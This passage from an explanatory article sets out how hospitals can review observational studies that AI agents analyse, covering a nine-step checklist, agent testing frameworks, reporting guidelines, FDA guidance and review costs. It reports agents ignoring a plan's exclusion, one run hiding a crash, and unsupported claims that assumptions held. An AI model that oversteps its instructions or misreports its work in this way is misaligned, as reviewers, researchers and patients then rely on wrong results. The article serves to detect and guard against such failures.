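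The 97% figure is probably too high, because Ghafouri designed both the errors and the rules, and included runs in the correct set only if they had passed the program, so the program could not raise false alarms on them. False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 1% of runs contained an error, only about a quarter of the best judge's warnings would point to a real error.

The tasks were also much shorter than a cohort study and involved no statistical models. The test by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that newer auditors may be far better. Even so, no auditor can catch a misreported value without the data to compare it with.

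### A review in nine steps

The following order starts with the choices on which everything else depends.

| Step | What to check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question and estimand | Patients, treatments, outcome and time limit | An answer to a different question, such as death in hospital instead of death within a year |
| 2. Data sources and links | The table, column, unit and join behind each variable | Prescriptions counted as doses, or one stay's results attached to another |
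| 3. Cohort | The count after each entry rule, and charts of patients kept and removed | Ineligible or missing patients |
| 4. Time zero | Dates of eligibility, treatment and start of follow-up | Immortal time bias |
| 5. Adjustment set | When staff measured each variable, and why it is in the model | Missing confounders, or adjustment for mediators and colliders |
| 6. Model formula | Every term in the code against the plan | A variable that the plan excluded |
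| 7. Diagnostics | The output of each test and what the agent did about a failure | Violated assumptions, or groups that barely overlap |
| 8. Rerun | The whole analysis, from raw data, outside the agent's session | Missing steps, or results from an older script |
| 9. Claims | Each statement in the report against an output file | Overclaiming, or a number from the wrong analysis |

If a step fails, the reviewer should have it corrected and then repeat the checks from the cohort onward, or from an earlier step if the fault was there. A correction can break something else, as some of the clarifications did in the Mayo Clinic test.

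**Question and data (steps 1 and 2).** The reviewer should restate the question in their own words before reading the agent's version. Someone who works with the hospital's database should confirm what each chosen column means. Wu and colleagues also recommend stating the exact boundary of every entry rule. Writing "follow-up of zero days or more" would probably have kept the 184 eyes in the analysis.

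**Cohort (step 3).** The agent should report how many patients remain after each rule, and the reviewer should compare those counts with another source, as Seto did. Then someone should read a random sample of charts. If all n sampled patients belong in the cohort, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level, so after 60 charts with no errors, up to about 5% of the cohort might not belong.

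Reviewers should also sample the patients whom the agent removed. For the first outcome, the faulty runs kept 5,794 of the 7,802 eyes in the Moorfields data and removed 2,008, including 184 (9%) that belonged in the analysis. Sampling the kept eyes could not have revealed this problem. A reviewer who sampled 30 of the removed eyes would have had a 94% chance of drawing at least one of the 184, but would still have had to recognise it as a mistake.

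**Time zero (step 4).** The simplest check is to list the three dates for about 20 patients, including some who died early. If follow-up starts before treatment in the treated group, or nearly all the early deaths are in the untreated group, the analysis may have immortal time bias. The reviewer should look at individual dates because a summary such as "we followed patients from admission" can sound sensible even when the analysis has this bias.

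**Adjustment (step 5).** A doctor who treated such patients should say why some got the drug and others did not, ideally before seeing the agent's list of variables. The reviewer can then look for reasons missing from the list and check that staff measured every variable before treatment. Negative controls can reveal some of the remaining bias.

**Formula and diagnostics (steps 6 and 7).** The reviewer should read the formula that the software ran, since agents may ignore an exclusion in the plan, as they did in the eye study. The reviewer should also check the number of rows going into the model. Wu and colleagues recommend fixing the programming language in advance, because the eye-study run that produced far too many rows had switched from R to Python. For diagnostics, the reviewer should look for the test's output in the log and not rely on a sentence saying that the assumptions held.

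**Rerun (step 8).** Someone other than the agent should run the final script on the original data in a fresh session. This shows whether the script is complete and produces the reported numbers. In the eye study, a reviewer who had kept the first script, from before the undisclosed crash, would have checked the wrong one.

**Claims (step 9).** Claim certificates like ProCARE's speed up this step, but a person still has to decide whether the wording is fair. The reviewer should also check whether the direction of each effect makes medical sense, and go back to the code if it doesn't.

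Programs can do much of the checking. For every study, they can count rows, compare the formula with a list of permitted variables, rerun the script, and match numbers to output files. Auditing models can search the code and logs for less predictable mistakes. Human reviewers are most useful for questions whose answers aren't in the files, such as what the doctor wanted to know, why patients got the drug, and what a column means at that hospital.

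### Before an agent's first study

A hospital can learn where an agent tends to fail before relying on it. Wu and colleagues propose a framework with seven parts:

1. Test the agent on a real dataset for which a validated analysis already exists.
2. Score each stage of the work separately, so that a good plan can't hide bad code.
3. Try different amounts of guidance, from the data alone to a full analysis plan.
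4. Inspect the formulas, entry rules and row structure as well as the results.
5. Compare the code directly with the plan.
6. Have a clinician check whether the interpretation makes sense.
7. Keep a list of recurring errors and use it to test the next version of the agent.

Parts 4 to 6 also belong in the review of every study, while the others are mainly for choosing and monitoring an agent. The framework suits hospitals because they can use an old, unpublished study of their own. But the framework comes from a pilot with one model and one dataset, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether reviewers who use it find more errors.

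The results of such a test can help a hospital decide how much to let the agent do alone. The perspective in *npj Digital Medicine* that described the smoking example proposes five levels of automation, from tightly supervised tasks to increasing autonomy. Its six recommendations are to keep to the field's established methods, reason explicitly about causes, make code and decisions transparent, set clear limits on the agent's autonomy, review every output critically, and keep a human accountable.

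A hospital can apply these principles stage by stage. For example, it might let an agent draw figures unsupervised but require a person to approve the cohort before any modelling starts. The platform that Frisch and colleagues tested paused for approval at four points, and reviewers changed its plans eight times across six analyses. If they had seen only the final rates, they would have had to spot each problem from those numbers.

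### Who is accountable

The people who publish a study are responsible for it, even if an agent wrote all the code. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has advised journals not to accept chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for the accuracy of the work. The committee also expects authors to disclose how they used AI.

Besides the general STROBE checklist, two reporting guidelines tell authors of observational studies what to disclose:

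- RECORD extends STROBE to routinely collected health data. It asks for the codes and algorithms that define the patients and variables, and for details of how the team linked and cleaned the data.
- TARGET, published in 2025, covers studies that emulate a randomised trial. It asks authors to specify the trial they had in mind and explain how they copied each part of it, including the start of follow-up.

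RECORD therefore gives a reviewer much of the information needed for steps 2 and 3, and TARGET gives much of it for steps 1, 4 and 5. But a reporting guideline does not require anyone to check that the report is true. Bann and colleagues found that language models can already write papers that appear to meet STROBE, so a completed checklist is weaker evidence of care than it was when a person had to do the work.

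Guidelines for research done jointly by people and AI are less developed. According to The Medical Republic's *‘Co-intelligence’ approach urged as AI reshapes medical research*, researchers writing in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026 were still calling for reporting standards. In the meantime, authors can report the same model, prompt and run details as in a preregistration. They can also name who checked each of the nine steps, because a named person is more likely to open the code than a team that has agreed in general to "human oversight".

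In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that Eid describes as the agency's first to deal explicitly with AI in drug submissions. The FDA asks companies to define the "context of use" (exactly which question the AI helps to answer, and how) and to supply evidence of the model's credibility in proportion to the risk. Companies would presumably need much less evidence for an agent that drafts a table for a programmer to recalculate than for one that produces the hazard ratio used as the main proof that a drug works.

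The draft does not bind companies or the FDA, and Eid still describes it as a draft in an account that includes events from early 2026. Eid also points out that a provider may update a model between the start of a study and its submission, so companies need to lock the version they use.

In December 2025, the FDA also stopped requiring identifiable patient data in some submissions for medical devices. This lets companies use large de-identified databases, but reviewers may then have no charts to sample in step 3. They would have to rely more on comparing counts and on earlier studies of how accurate the database's codes are.

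### Does review use up the time saved?

Wu and colleagues call the work of checking an agent's code line by line a "verification time-tax" and argue that it offsets much of the speed gained from automation. They don't report how many hours it took. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. The time saved on a study is

(H + h) − (R + pF)

where H is the time a person would need to do the analysis, h is the time to review that person's work, R is the time to review the agent's work, p is the chance that the review finds a serious problem, and F is the time to fix the problem and check again. The agent's own running time doesn't count if nobody has to wait for it.

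In the study by Frisch and colleagues, an experienced programmer would have needed at least 20 hours per condition. Suppose that reviewing the programmer's work would take 4 hours and reviewing the agent's 10, and that half of the agent's studies need another 6 hours of fixes. The total is then 24 hours with the programmer and an average of 13 with the agent. The agent saves 11 hours, or a little under half, which is a large saving but much less than you would expect from the platform's short running time. If the reviewer repeated the whole analysis independently, the review would take about 20 hours and the saving would fall to 1 hour.

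Review should take less work as a hospital gains experience, because it can reuse its automated checks and its notes on what each column means. Skipping steps to save time is riskier, because the checks that take reviewers the longest, such as reading charts and asking doctors about treatment decisions, are also the ones software is least able to do.

Review also limits how many studies a hospital can use. In the example, a study takes an average of 13 hours to review and fix, so a statistician with 26 hours a week for this work can approve two a week, however many the agents produce. The hospital therefore has to decide which studies get a full review. A count of last year's admissions may need only steps 1 to 3, a rerun and a check of the wording, while a comparison of two treatments needs all nine steps.

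How much an agent saves also depends on who is using it. Wu and colleagues expect experienced data scientists to benefit most, since they can audit code quickly, and see high risks for novices who can't. A doctor without a statistician may have the most to gain, because the alternative is often no study at all, but that doctor also has to find someone who can review the agent's work.
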